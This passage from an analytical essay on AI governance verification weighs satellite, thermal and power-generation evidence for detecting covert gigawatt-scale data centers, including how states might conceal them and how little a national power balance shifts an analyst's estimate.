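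The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, it argues that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even large ones can look too much like other buildings. The two conclusions are compatible, since a classifier can recognize every data center and still be a poor search tool if it also flags many other buildings. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. A gigawatt site should be easier to pick out than a 10 MW one, because few other buildings need so much cooling or such large power lines.

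FAS found images much more useful for following construction. The company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be only nearing completion in August. A hidden gigawatt site would take many months to build, which would give analysts repeated chances to notice it before it used much electricity.

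Once a site is finished, ordinary images show little about whether it is running. Analysts can count the fans but can't tell how fast they are turning. FAS reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW for the original Colossus data center in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW.

Thermal images might fill this gap. SatVu, which sells them, claims that it can detect when a data center starts operating, sometimes weeks before the owner announces it, and that the heat pattern changes with the workload. FAS leaves thermal imaging to future research. SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, launched only in March 2026.

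Wasil and colleagues consider infrared especially promising because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask, though they mention that an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. As with the wet cooling towers at power plants, a thermal image may also show only that the equipment is running, not how much power the site uses.

### What a generation estimate would add

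Estimating generation may still be worthwhile because it can fail for different reasons than a search for buildings does. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about power monitoring in general. A data center disguised as an ordinary building may still draw a suspicious amount of electricity. If an underground site has its own coal plant, for example, the operator can hide the chips and cooling but can't easily hide the plant's smoke and vapor.

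Generation estimates can also help check a specific suspicion. Suppose analysts find a large unexplained building beside a power plant that the government lists as closed. A vapor plume wouldn't show what the building contained, but it would show that the plant was running, which would make a request for an inspection much stronger.

However, a government that wanted to hide a data center could easily avoid these favorable situations. It could connect the data center to the grid, where its demand would be spread across hundreds of plants and go unnoticed, or build a gas plant with good exhaust treatment. It could also report the electricity use accurately but call the site a smelter. If analysts have already found the data center, they can estimate its load better from its cooling equipment than from the country's power plants.

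Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the example country is hiding a 1 GW data center. An alarm from the national balance would raise that to only about 5.2%. Now suppose the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that one particular plant of average size is supplying the data center. With an error of 0.2 GW, an alarm at that plant would raise the chance to about 50%, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

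The initial 5% is a guess. *Additional research for Plan A*, which lists open questions behind a proposal for governing AI, says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them. For a large country, the case against estimating generation seems stronger, because the national balance barely changes that guess, whatever its starting value. An estimate is worth making mainly when other evidence already points to a particular plant, or when the whole power system is only a few times larger than the load in question.
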